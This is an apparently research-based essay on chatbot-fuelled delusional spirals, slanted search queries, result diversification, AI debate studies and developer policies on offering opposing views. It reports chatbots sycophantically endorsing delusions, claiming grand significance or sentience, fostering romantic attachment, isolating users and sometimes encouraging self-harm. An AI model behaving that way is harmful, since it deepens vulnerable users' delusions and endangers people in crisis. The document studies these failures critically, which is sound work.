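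By late 2025, the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel harmed by chatbots, had documented almost 300 cases. Reporters had linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths. Clinical evidence is thinner. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a detailed report on one patient by Pierre and colleagues and a review of psychiatrists' notes by Olsen and colleagues. The review found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have been harmful.

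Moore and colleagues collected the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. A language model labelled the 391,562 messages, and its labels matched the researchers' 78% of the time on a test sample. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way. In 37.5%, the chatbot told the user that they or their ideas had grand significance, and in 21.2% it implied that it was sentient. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average.

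Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used largely the same logs to study who was influencing whom. Chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3% of theirs. The team built a statistical model that uses earlier messages to predict whether the next one will endorse a delusion, with each message's influence allowed to fade over time.

A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot, but most of the effect faded within a reply or two. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker and lasted somewhat longer. The largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's messages on its own later ones, which took about two and a half of its messages to fade by half. New delusional messages often arrived before the influence of earlier ones had faded, so the influence built up. On average, the chatbot's earlier messages roughly tripled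 the odds that its next one would endorse a delusion. This is good evidence that each agreement makes the next more likely, at least on the chatbot's side.

The study is weaker evidence that chatbots cause delusions. A model that included the chatbot's influence on the user predicted the messages much better than one without it, but this shows only that delusional messages from the chatbot tended to come before delusional messages from the user. Someone entering a manic episode might write increasingly strange messages whatever the chatbot replied, and its replies might just reflect the episode. People with delusions have long built them around television and radio, which may shape what a delusion is about without causing it. Mehta and colleagues say that an experiment that deliberately varied how a chatbot treats such people could settle the question but would be unethical.

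The sample is also selective, because the users came forward when they felt harmed, and Moore and colleagues left out logs with no sign of delusions. It would therefore miss anyone a chatbot had talked out of a delusion, and the corrective dialogues with conspiracy believers suggest that such people may exist. The logs can show what happens during a spiral, but not how common spirals are or how many people would have become ill anyway.

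### People in crisis

Two of the best-known cases involve teenagers who died by suicide. Sewell Setzer III, 14, had used Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. Adam Raine, 16, had confided in ChatGPT. One of the 19 people in the chat-log study also died by suicide, while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

Moore and colleagues found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and checked each one by hand. The chatbot acknowledged the person's pain in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts about others, it discouraged violence 16.7% of the time. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, 17% and 33%.

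Acknowledging someone's feelings can be appropriate, since talking about suicidal thoughts can help. It becomes dangerous when a chatbot keeps sympathizing without ever guiding the person toward safety. But suicide rarely has one cause, and we can't tell from a log what a person would have done after a different reply. The percentages also come from so few messages and so few people that they are weak evidence about chatbots in general.

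Search engines respond to a crisis more mechanically. Google, for example, shows a helpline above the results of many searches about suicide. Persuasion over the past month doesn't affect whether the notice appears, but the search engine has to recognise the query, and someone who types only that they are tired of everything may not see it. A good chatbot could respond to such a hint by asking about it. The chat-log studies included no search histories, so they don't show whether a chatbot or a search engine is safer for a person in crisis.

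### How newer models score

Most of the logs come from models that companies have since replaced. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on 589 excerpts from real conversations with 18 of these users. The researchers gave each model the conversation up to one of the user's messages and had another model judge its reply. The figures in the first column of results are high partly because the researchers chose excerpts where the original chatbot had behaved badly.

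| Behaviour in replies | Original chatbots | GPT-4o, tested again | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional content | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Romantic or personal attachment | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Encouraging or assisting harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

GPT-5.4 also discouraged harm in 63.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 25.0% for the original chatbots, but more than a third of its replies still contained no discouragement. Results for other companies' models varied widely, and newer and larger models were not consistently safer. A version of Grok 4.20 produced delusional content in about 70% of its replies and encouraged or assisted harm in 11.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed attachment to the user twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (27.0% against 13.6%).

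The test also provides the most direct evidence on conversation length, because the researchers could add earlier messages from the same conversation and leave everything else unchanged. With 350 more messages, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Adding 100 messages raised delusional content by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers adjusted for the original chatbot's behavior. Sycophancy did not clearly change. Longer conversations therefore seem to increase delusional content and weaken safeguards more than they increase sycophancy.

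These scores may overstate the problem, because each model had to take over a conversation that another chatbot had already led astray, and a better model might never have let it get that far. They may also understate it, because the test left out the memory features that carry details from one chat to the next. Most of the original chatbots were GPT-4o, yet GPT-4o did much better in the test than they had. Something about everyday use may therefore make the behaviour worse. The newest models in the test, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, now have successors.

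Tests with simulated patients also gave mixed results for older models. *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025), designed with clinical psychologists, scored 12 models on how well they supported a patient over several turns, and all averaged below 4 out of 6.

If earlier messages are part of the problem, the person with the medicine might get a better reply by opening a new chat with memory switched off and asking about the metallic taste without mentioning poison. The new chat would not include the assistant's earlier agreement, although the person might still remember it.

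## What happens when people are shown opposing views

People can make a question less slanted, for example by asking about a metallic taste without mentioning poison. Few think to do this, so researchers have tried to counter slanted questions in other ways. They have reminded people to search more widely, mixed opposing pages into the results, labelled pages by viewpoint, and had AIs argue both sides. These methods often change what people read but change their beliefs less reliably.

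### Search terms that carry a belief

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, with 21 studies and 9,906 people. In the narrow search effect, people word their searches to fit what they already believe, and search tools return whatever matches the wording most closely. Their beliefs then change less than they would have if they had seen a wider range of results.

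In the first study, 768 people rated their beliefs on topics such as caffeine and nuclear energy and wrote search terms to learn more. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated which way each term leaned. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned one way, and these tended to lean towards the writer's own belief. In another study, 713 people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. The link between belief and wording was stronger there (a correlation of 0.34, where 1 would be a perfect match), but only 8% said they had written their term to confirm what they believed, so most of the slant seems to be unintentional.

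Leung and Urminsky tested the effect of slanted wording by randomly giving people one of two opposite terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Across six topics, 1,658 people searched Google with their term and then rated their beliefs. Another 774 read the reply that ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, gave to one of the terms. The last two columns of the table show how much beliefs differed between people assigned opposite terms, in standard deviations.

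| Topic | Correlation between belief and people's own wording | Gap after Google | Gap after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine and health | 0.13 | 1.08 | unclear |
| Future gas prices | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Future crime rates | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Nuclear energy | 0.19 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Economic effect of coronavirus | 0.24 | 0.50 | not tested |
| Bitcoin and society | 0.21 | 0.69 | not tested |

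ChatGPT's replies on caffeine also changed beliefs, but the effect size printed in the paper doesn't match its significance test. Of the other three topics, the single answer had about the same effect as the list of search results on one, a larger effect on another and a smaller effect on the third. These results give no reason to think that either format is generally more vulnerable to slanted wording.

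The results themselves caused these gaps. When 251 people thought they were seeing results for a slanted term but all saw the same balanced page, their beliefs didn't differ. Slanted results can affect choices too. In a laboratory study, 346 students in the Netherlands searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then picked an energy drink to take home. Of those who searched for benefits, 52% took the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who searched for risks.

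These experiments exaggerate the effect of ordinary searching, because they gave everyone a slanted search term and most people don't write one. A study of 751 people comes closer to normal use. Half searched Google with their own term for caffeine's health effects, and half used "caffeine health benefits and risks". Beliefs before the search predicted beliefs afterwards a little less strongly in the second group (a slope of 0.55 instead of 0.64). In the group that used their own terms, the researchers estimated that the wording accounted for 0.045 of the slope, or about 7%. Narrow wording is therefore a small part of why people keep their beliefs after looking up caffeine. It probably matters more when someone asks for proof that their medicine is poisoning them, because that request is much more slanted than a typical search about caffeine.

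### Reminders and broader results

People may not correct the slant themselves, even when they search again. Leung and Urminsky had some of 130 people run a second search on caffeine to see whether they would notice that their first had been narrow. The people who searched twice ended up with beliefs at least as close to their starting ones as the people who searched once.

Asking people a question before they searched worked better. The researchers gave 431 people a search term about either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, and asked half of them how their beliefs might have differed with the opposite term. Among those who weren't asked, the benefits group ended up 1.67 points more positive about caffeine than the risks group on a seven-point scale. The question reduced that gap to 0.87 points. This is a better result than the paper's phrase "limited efficacy" suggests, but a search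 engine would have to ask before every search, and many people would skip the question.

Other reminders have had less effect. *MetaCues* (2026) describes a tool meant to encourage critical thinking during AI-assisted searches. In a study of 146 people, those who used it were more confident in their opinions but didn't make significantly more queries. Greater confidence is an improvement only if the opinions are well founded. People even seemed to use the coaching chatbot that Bink and colleagues tested as a substitute for checking.

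Leung and Urminsky then changed only the results, using a search engine and a chatbot they had built. People wrote their own queries and didn't know that some of them would get broader results than they had asked for.

| Tool and topic | People | How the researchers broadened the results | Average belief with ordinary results | Average belief with broader results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine, ageing and thinking ability | 770 | Combined results from both sides | 3.28 | 3.88 |
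| Search engine, caffeine | 193 | Alternated the person's own results with results for "caffeine health risks and benefits" | 4.22 | 4.72 |
| Chatbot, ageing and thinking ability | 793 | Told ChatGPT to cover pros, cons and several perspectives | 3.40 | 3.98 |

Higher numbers mean a more positive view of caffeine or of how thinking changes with age. In a further experiment with 333 people, results for their own caffeine searches left them about as negative about caffeine as results for "caffeine health risks" did, while broader results left them more positive. In all four experiments, people rated the broader results just as useful and relevant as the ordinary ones, even though search companies have good reason to worry that people will reject answers to questions they didn't ask.

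In the two experiments on ageing, broader results moved beliefs by 0.60 points when shown as a list and by 0.58 points when given in a chatbot's answer of about 250 words. The comparison is rough because the researchers ran the experiments separately and used different texts, so the similarity may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that opposing material can affect beliefs even when a model condenses it.

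These findings don't show that people became more accurate. Broader results made the average belief more positive, which is an improvement only if ordinary results had made it too negative. The averages also don't show whether the most convinced people changed their minds. Leung and Urminsky expect broader results to have less effect on people with strong views. They also warn that where false claims are common, broader results would make those claims a smaller share of what some people see but expose other people to them.

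Some search tools already broaden queries automatically. When the researchers tried Microsoft's early AI version of Bing, it turned "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons". It didn't do this consistently, and a slanted search about caffeine still shifted beliefs.

### How a recommender diversifies a list

Running a second, balanced search is one way to broaden a list. Search engines and recommenders can also choose more varied items from the results they already have. A well-known rule for this comes from Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*. They called it maximal marginal relevance. The system fills the list one place at a time, and for each place it picks the item with the highest score:

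score = λ × relevance to the query − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest item already chosen

The setting λ (lambda) runs from 0 to 1. At 1, the system ranks by relevance alone. Lower values penalise items that are similar to those already on the list.

Suppose three pages match the search about the poisonous medicine. Their scores are invented. A forum thread has the highest relevance, so it comes first at any setting above 0. The table shows which of the other two comes second at different settings.

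| Page | Relevance | Similarity to the first thread | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second thread with nearly the same story | 0.85 | 0.90 | −0.025 | 0.675 |
| Health service page on side effects | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

At 0.5, the second thread scores 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.5 × 0.90 = −0.025, so the health service page ranks second. At 0.9, the penalty for repetition is so small that the second thread ranks second instead. The order changes at about 0.74.

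In *Summarization*, Goldstein and Carbonell tried the rule on five students, who compared two lists without knowing how each was made. Four of the five chose the more varied list for a final search task. One student would have used it to find a topic and then switched to the ordinary ranking for more on that topic. The researchers had a similar strategy, starting with λ at about 0.3 to explore and raising it to about 0.7 to focus.

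The rule removes repetition but doesn't necessarily add disagreement. As with the variety score that Aral and colleagues used, a rebuttal can count as very similar to the claim it refutes, so the rule could push it down the list. The formula also doesn't account for whether a page is true. To show opposing views reliably, a system has to identify which side each page takes.

*Bursting Your (Filter) Bubble* (Resnick, Garrett and colleagues, 2013) describes a news site that grouped articles about the same event into clusters, each stressing a different aspect. Its users read more varied stories than people who saw a random list. The review also suggests setting a higher quality bar for articles that readers will disagree with, so that the ones they see are hard to dismiss.

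### From a list to a paragraph

Goldstein and Carbonell also used their rule to write summaries. The program split a document into sentences, dropped those unrelated to the query, used the rule to choose from the rest, and printed the chosen sentences in their original order. When it summarised a dissertation of 3,772 sentences, one of the chosen sentences referred to symbols that the summary never explained. One side's argument can likewise lose its meaning when it is taken out of context.

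A language model writes new sentences, so its wording determines how much space each view gets and whether "but" or "although" joins them. One clause can make the forum thread or the health service page seem unimportant. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, cites research showing that both language models' summaries of users' posts and the reference summaries used for comparison can underrepresent views in the originals.

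Adding a brief mention of the opposing view to an AI answer may do little to change beliefs. In the study by Leung and Urminsky, ChatGPT answered a question about caffeine's health benefits and added that too much can cause insomnia and a fast heartbeat. Its replies to other slanted queries also acknowledged the opposite view, but people's beliefs still followed the slant of the query. The chatbot that did shift beliefs had instructions to cover both sides throughout its answer. The opposing view is harder to skip in an answer like that than in a list of search results.

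### Labels that show which side a page takes

Labels could make opposing pages easier to find in a list. In *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People*, Wu, Draws and colleagues (2023) at Maastricht University tested labels on people with strong opinions about atheism, intellectual property rights or school uniforms. In the first experiment, they asked 203 people to imagine that a friend had talked passionately about the topic over dinner, and then to look it up.

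Some participants saw plain results. Others saw a label on each result (against, neutral or in favour), and a third group also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced each label. The first four results were either all neutral or all opposed to the participant's view.

The researchers measured the variety of each person's clicks with the Shannon index, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of clicks on each of the three stances. The index ranges from 0, when all clicks go to one stance, to about 1.1, when they are divided evenly among the three. On pages that opened with neutral results, the average was 0.24 with plain results, 0.55 with labels and 0.63 with labels and highlighting. Labels made a smaller difference on pages that opened with opposing results. Adding highlighting to the labels made no detectable difference.

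Opinions moved by a little over one point on a seven-point scale in every group, with or without labels. This is weak evidence about beliefs in either direction. Participants started at the ends of the scale, with little or no room to become more extreme, so the experiment could barely have detected any hardening of their views.

People can also click on a wider variety of pages without seeing more opposing views. People who saw plain results mostly clicked the neutral pages at the top, while labels drew people towards pages that took a side. In a second experiment with 257 people, Cau and Tintarev (2024) found in *Navigating the Thin Line* that labels shifted clicks from neutral pages to pages that agreed with the reader. A label reading "supports the claim that this drug is toxic" might lead a frightened patient to the forum thread.

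The second experiment gave weaker support for labels overall. The labels' effect on variety (p = 0.026) did not meet the threshold of 0.0063 that the researchers had set because they were testing eight hypotheses. It met the threshold only after they removed the 49 people who had clicked nothing. Removing people for something they did during the experiment can make the groups differ in ways unrelated to the labels.

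The position of results had a clearer effect. Cau and Tintarev showed some participants a nearly balanced page of search results and others a page that favored the opposing view. On the pages that favored the opposing view, most clicks went to opposing results. Even people with strong opinions will open a result they disagree with when it is near the top, at least on subjects like school uniforms.

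Feedback on what people have already read can help a little. A browser extension called Balancer used a stick figure to show users the left-right balance of their news reading. According to Resnick and colleagues, early analysis found a small but noticeable move towards more balanced reading.

### Whether opposing views backfire

Showing people opposing views could do harm if it made them defend their beliefs more strongly, which researchers call a backfire effect. Wu and colleagues cite Nyhan and Reifler's influential 2010 paper on failed corrections and a 2018 paper by Bail and colleagues, *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*. Resnick and colleagues also warn that information against someone's view can make attitudes more polarised, so exposure alone is not a complete remedy.

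A review by Resnick and colleagues cites a study by Munson and Resnick in which some readers preferred collections of political articles that included a few they disagreed with, while others were averse to being challenged. But the review also reports that people are drawn to views like their own far more strongly than they are repelled by opposing ones. Many people who never read the other side may therefore not be avoiding it, and a well-placed article could reach them.

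In the second Maastricht experiment, 49 people (19% of participants) clicked nothing, and 65% of them had seen a page tilted against their view. If the two groups were about the same size, roughly 25% of people with tilted pages left without clicking, compared with 13% of people with balanced ones. One participant complained that many results were already labelled "Against". Cau and Tintarev call this a "potential backfire effect", but leaving without clicking doesn't show that people became more convinced of their view. Some may just have wanted to finish a short paid task.

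Other evidence suggests that people more often ignore opposing views than harden against them. *From SERPs to Sound* (2026) cites studies that found people with strong attitudes engage less with diverse views and are unlikely to change their minds. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), 391 people read comments on universal basic income, penalty shootouts or weight-loss drugs, and on average moved slightly towards more balanced positions. Part of that shift may have occurred because extreme ratings often move towards the middle when people answer twice.

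Costello and colleagues ran a harder test, in which conversations challenged conspiracy beliefs that participants had named themselves. Belief fell even among the most convinced. The opposing assistant that Sharma and colleagues tested had no clear effect on opinions in either direction. Opposing views may still backfire with some people or on some subjects, especially in a political feed where nobody asked for the other side's posts, but there is little support for predicting that they generally backfire in search and chat.

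### Assistants that argue more than one side

An assistant can supply missing arguments without taking a side. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested a bot that added new points to group discussions. When the researchers labelled it an AI moderator, groups produced about 8% more distinct arguments than groups without it, and people noticed hearing more new ones. Hearing more arguments doesn't necessarily change anyone's mind, though.

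Talking with a chatbot may also do less than group discussion to bring political opponents closer together. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared 4,088 conversations between people and language models with earlier deliberative polls, events in which members of the public discuss an issue before giving their opinions. The polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 on the study's scale, while the chatbot conversations left it practically unchanged (+0.03). The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and a group event differs from a private chat in many ways. Still, the study found no sign that the chatbots drove the parties further apart.

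In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of the user. AI safety researchers developed debate so that people could supervise systems with more knowledge than they have, but it also tests whether two AIs inform people better than one.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 68 people, half with mainstream views on Covid and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether factual claims were true, for instance that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. In some sessions, one GPT-4o adviser argued for an answer the researchers had assigned, which was right about half the time. In others, two GPT-4o advisers argued for opposite answers. Participants could question the advisers in both kinds of session.

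| Sessions | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Two advisers, all participants | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| One adviser, all participants | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Two advisers, sceptical participants | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| One adviser, sceptical participants | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Having two advisers instead of one clearly helped people with mainstream views, who ended up 15.2 percentage points more accurate. Sceptics ended up 4.7 points more accurate, but that difference could be due to chance.

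*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and little-known science topics such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who questioned a single adviser. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its rise may have been a recovery from an unlucky start. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, and by a rough calculation the final gap of 9 points could easily be chance.

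Both experiments set a low bar for the single adviser, since it argued for the wrong answer about as often as the right one. The figures from Rahman and colleagues make it possible to estimate how accurate one adviser must be to do as well as two. People ended up correct in 83.9% of sessions when the single adviser argued for the truth and in 37.4% when it argued against it. If it argues for the truth a share *p* of the time, it matches the debate when

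83.9*p* + 37.4(1 − *p*) = 70.1

which gives a *p* of about 0.70. An assistant that is right more often than that would, on these numbers, leave people better informed than two assistants arguing. The chatbots in NPR's audit debunked foreign propaganda about three-quarters of the time, which is close to the line.

The same figures are evidence against backfire. People switched to the single adviser's answer in about 60% of the sessions where it disagreed with them, although Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement "frequently triggers resistance". If anything, people switched too easily. When the adviser was wrong, half of those who had been right adopted its answer.

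Participants who began with the wrong answer are the most like someone with a harmful belief. Of those with mainstream views, 78% corrected their answer after a single adviser argued for the truth, about 43% after two advisers debated, and 9% after a single adviser agreed with the mistake. Each figure comes from 40 to about 80 sessions, on claims that mattered less to people than their own health. If the pattern holds for private fears, the person with the medicine would gain most from one assistant that correctly contradicted them. A debate would help less, but it would protect them from an assistant that agreed about the poisoning.

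## Whether assistants should show opposing views by design

An assistant that contradicts people helps those who are wrong but can mislead those who are right. Designers don't know which users will be wrong, so they have to decide in advance when an assistant should disagree unprompted. They also have to decide how it should disagree, because telling someone that others disagree is different from telling them they are wrong.

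### Four positions on design

Urminsky, who ran the narrow-search experiments with Leung, argues for showing a wider range of views by default. In Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026), he suggests that tools should correct for the often unintentional slant in people's questions. He would keep the most relevant material, since people usually want it, and add information that covers the rest of the topic. Some questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is, need only a direct answer.

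Others would show disagreement only where informed people disagree. Showing an opposing view suggests that a question is open, which is misleading if the question is settled. In the debate experiment by Rahman and colleagues, a single adviser did more good than two opposing ones if it was right more than about 70% of the time. An assistant that knows the answer should therefore usually just give it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, mostly takes this approach.

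A third position leaves the choice to the user. Adults can ask for the other side when they want it, and someone rehearsing for a debate may want only one side. OpenAI also appeals to this idea in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which says AI should let people "explore, debate, and create without arbitrary restrictions".

The last position holds that when someone is in distress, getting them safely through the crisis matters more than settling whether they are right. A terrified person may be unable to weigh arguments, and an assistant that argues with them can become another opponent.

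### Opposing views, corrections and uncertainty

An opposing view is a position or evidence that counts against the user's belief. A correction is a statement that a claim is false, with an explanation of why. A statement of uncertainty describes how much the assistant, or anyone else, doesn't know.

The wrong wording can mislead people even if every sentence is accurate. "Some doctors think these tablets are safe" makes a well-established fact sound like an opinion, and "Nobody can be sure these tablets are safe" makes it sound unknown. "Your tablets are fine" is too confident, because the assistant hasn't seen the tablets.

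### Five cases

The table shows what each position would probably recommend in five conversations.

| What the user believes or plans | Disagree by default | Disagree where informed people do | Leave it to the user | Put care first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes on the wealthy should rise | Add the case against | Set out both sides | Argue the side requested | No change |
| Vaccination makes people more likely to die | Add the case that it doesn't | Correct the claim | Answer the question as worded | Acknowledge the fear, then correct the claim |
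| The neighbours are spying | Argue that they aren't | No clear recommendation | Help look for evidence | Ask how the person is coping |
| Cutting off the family is the right step | Argue for staying in touch | No clear recommendation | Help with the plan | Ask about safety and other support |
| A prescribed medicine is poisoning them | Add evidence that it is safe | Correct the claim | List toxic effects if asked | Calm the person and suggest a pharmacist |

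The tax question is the best case for showing an opposing view, because people disagree about fairness as well as economics. OpenAI's example of a good answer covers revenue and fairness on one side and investment and capital flight on the other, without a verdict. The first two positions both lead to an answer like this, but it would be wrong to treat the factual parts the same way, since someone who asks how much a tax raised last year needs a figure. Leaving the choice to the user suits the debater but fails anyone who slants the question by accident. Care helps only if the person is upset, and treating a political opinion as a symptom would be insulting.

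An assistant should correct the vaccine claim, one of the false statements in the UK trial by Luettgau and colleagues. If it disagreed with users by default, it would give people who believe the claim the right information, but only as one side of an argument. It would also present arguments against vaccine safety to people who correctly think vaccines are safe. Rahman and colleagues found that half of the people who started with the right answer gave it up when a single adviser argued against it.

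An assistant that corrects a false claim about vaccines can also go wrong if it treats every question about them as settled. It may still be uncertain, for example, whether a particular vaccine causes a rare side effect in one age group. An assistant that answers the question as worded could list real deaths after vaccination without comparing them with deaths among unvaccinated people. If the assistant offers sympathy instead of a correction, a parent who hears only that their fear is understandable still won't know that the claim is false.

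When a user believes the neighbours are spying on them, the assistant can't honestly correct the belief, because it doesn't know whether the belief is false. Some neighbours do point cameras at other people's windows. The second position offers little guidance, because experts have no view on this person's neighbours. An assistant that argues the neighbours are innocent is guessing, and one that helps collect evidence may feed a delusion. The assistant can honestly say that it doesn't know, and ask what the person has seen and what else could explain it.

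OpenAI's rules for a similar case, in which a user says that newscasters can read their thoughts, depend on whether the user is distressed. If the user seems calm, OpenAI approves of a reply that asks whether the newscasters ever failed to mention what the user was thinking. If the user says it is stressing them out, OpenAI marks down the same reply for ignoring the distress. It prefers one that expresses sympathy, says the assistant can't tell why newscasters would single them out, and suggests talking to a clinician or someone they trust.

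That seems right for a belief that newscasters can read minds, but a belief that neighbours are spying is much more plausible. Someone whose neighbour really is stalking them would also be distressed, and might need the police more than a clinician. An assistant that puts care first should therefore ask about immediate danger without assuming that the fear is a symptom.

Cutting off one's family is a decision, so an assistant may have nothing to correct except the beliefs behind it. The decision could be a sensible escape from violence or, as with Eugene Torres, part of a delusional spiral. If the user is escaping violence, arguing for staying in touch could be dangerous. Helping without comment could also be dangerous if the user is delusional, especially if the assistant has spent weeks agreeing that the family is to blame.

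The assistant can still help here by asking how a sister or parent would describe the same events. It should also admit that it has heard only one side. In an example from OpenAI, a user wants to stop talking to all their friends. In the approved reply, the assistant accepts that a short break can be fine, warns that losing all contact may make the user lonelier, and suggests that the user share their feelings with the friends. OpenAI rejects a reply in which the assistant invites the user to "focus on what you already have here with me". The assistant would be too cautious if it treated every break with family as a crisis.

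The medicine case needs both a correction and a statement of uncertainty. The assistant can explain that the medicine isn't a poison at the prescribed dose and that a metallic taste is a known side effect, but it can't rule out a pharmacy error or an unusual reaction. Similarly, for a user who gets dizzy when standing up, OpenAI approves of a reply that explains the likely cause, mentions other possible causes and says when to see a doctor, but rejects one that only gives a diagnosis.

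An opposing view would add little, since saying "some people believe this drug is toxic" makes the forum thread seem more credible than it is. A list of toxic effects, even one the user asked for, could leave out how rare they are, and sympathy alone might sound like agreement.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, suggests that the model imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and look for the best reply to all of them. If 1,000 people wrote about a metallic taste and a fear of poisoning, most would probably have an ordinary side effect, but a few might have the wrong tablets. A reply would serve both groups if it told them not to stop taking the tablets suddenly without advice, told them to call a pharmacist that day, and listed the symptoms that needed urgent help.

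### False balance

Giving a weak view as much room as a strong one creates false balance. The usual remedy is to give each view space in proportion to its support. OpenAI tells its models to allocate attention to views "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support" and to avoid false neutrality where no valid opposing view exists.

Widely accepted views can conflict with the evidence. More web pages answer "yes" to medical questions than "no", so an assistant that judged support by counting pages could give most of the space to a popular mistake. Assistants should rely on evidence for factual questions. Acceptance is a better guide on questions of value, where the user may want to know what other people think.

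Anthropic asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence, even when that conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. This protects users when official advice is out of date, but it also means a model can wrongly reject good advice, which is a serious risk on vaccines.

### Paternalism and irritation

Some critics would call it paternalistic to give people views they didn't ask for. Urminsky partly agrees, and warns that researchers would be wrong to call a tool harmful for failing to produce an outcome its users never wanted. People who search for caffeine's benefits to win an argument with a friend need a one-sided answer. But when he and Leung asked, people searching about caffeine mostly wanted to understand the subject better. He expects different answers on heated political issues, so the argument that opposing views serve users' own goals is weakest there.

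Letting people switch off opposing views answers much of the objection to showing them by default. Anthropic lets users turn off some cautious behaviour, such as suggestions of professional help when they only want to vent, provided there are no signs of risk. But a person in a delusional spiral may be the first to switch off disagreement, so some rules have to stay on.

Direct persuasion raises a similar tension. OpenAI lets its models explain that a theory has no factual support, but tells them not to try to persuade users unless asked. The conspiracy experiments suggest that this restraint makes the models little less effective at correcting false beliefs. Costello and colleagues found that an AI told only to inform people reduced belief about as much as one told to persuade them.

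People may also find unrequested views annoying. According to Chicago Booth Review, Urminsky often hears "Just give the answer" when he suggests changing Google. He finds people more open to changing chatbots, because they have seen companies adjust them after complaints about flattery. In his experiments, people rated broader results just as useful as ordinary ones, but they were paid to take part and couldn't switch to a rival assistant. When Rathje and colleagues tested chatbots, users saw the sycophantic ones as less biased than the disagreeable ones, so a company that adds disagreement may lose customers to one that doesn't.

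Unneeded balance can itself be a fault. When a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, OpenAI wants a plain yes and rejects a reply that also urges the user to reflect on the country's failings.

Moving the opposing view to a closing caveat might irritate people less, but Leung and Urminsky found that such caveats do little to offset a slanted answer.

### Who decides which views count

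Every rule about showing opposing views gives power to whoever decides which views are serious enough to show, and a few companies make that decision for more than a billion people. Anthropic acknowledges that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

A company can't avoid this power by declining to take a side. If its assistant just follows the wording of the query, the answer depends on who has published matching material. In the data voids that Aslett and colleagues described, the matching material often came from publishers of false stories.

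OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) replies that publishing the rules lets outsiders tell whether a behaviour is a mistake or a policy, and criticise it. The company also collects public feedback and promises never to use hidden instructions to deliberately make ChatGPT less objective, but its own staff still approve the final text. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, points out that Anthropic doesn't explain who has to approve changes to its constitution.

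Businesses that build on these models also have some control over whether an assistant shows opposing views. OpenAI lets them tell a model to argue against affirmative action, for example, and acknowledges that users may not know about the instruction. Anthropic lets them turn off balanced perspectives and gives debate practice as a reason to do so. A promise about ChatGPT doesn't protect someone who uses the same model through another company's app.

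Companies also make important choices without announcing them. Aral and colleagues link the surge in Google's AI overviews on Covid to President Trump's order ending federal efforts against online misinformation, but they show only that the surge came after the order. Their two rounds of searches were about ten months apart, and overviews spread to many other topics in that time. Still, outsiders have to guess at the reason, which is a good argument for disclosure.

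### What developers have committed to

OpenAI gives each of its rules a level that determines who can override it.

| Rule | Level | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Don't encourage self-harm, delusions or mania | Root | Neither businesses nor users |
| Don't undermine the user's ties to other people | Root | Neither businesses nor users |
| Be objective and honest, and don't be sycophantic | User | Businesses or users, by explicit instruction |
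| Express uncertainty | Guideline | Businesses or users, even by implication |

OpenAI's rules combine several of these positions. Models give balanced answers by default, and users can turn this off, but the protections for people in danger always apply. OpenAI explains that objectivity shouldn't "quietly drift" with the mood of a conversation, so a user who wants a different stance has to ask for it. Expressing uncertainty is less strongly protected, although the honesty rule also requires models to be clear about what they don't know.

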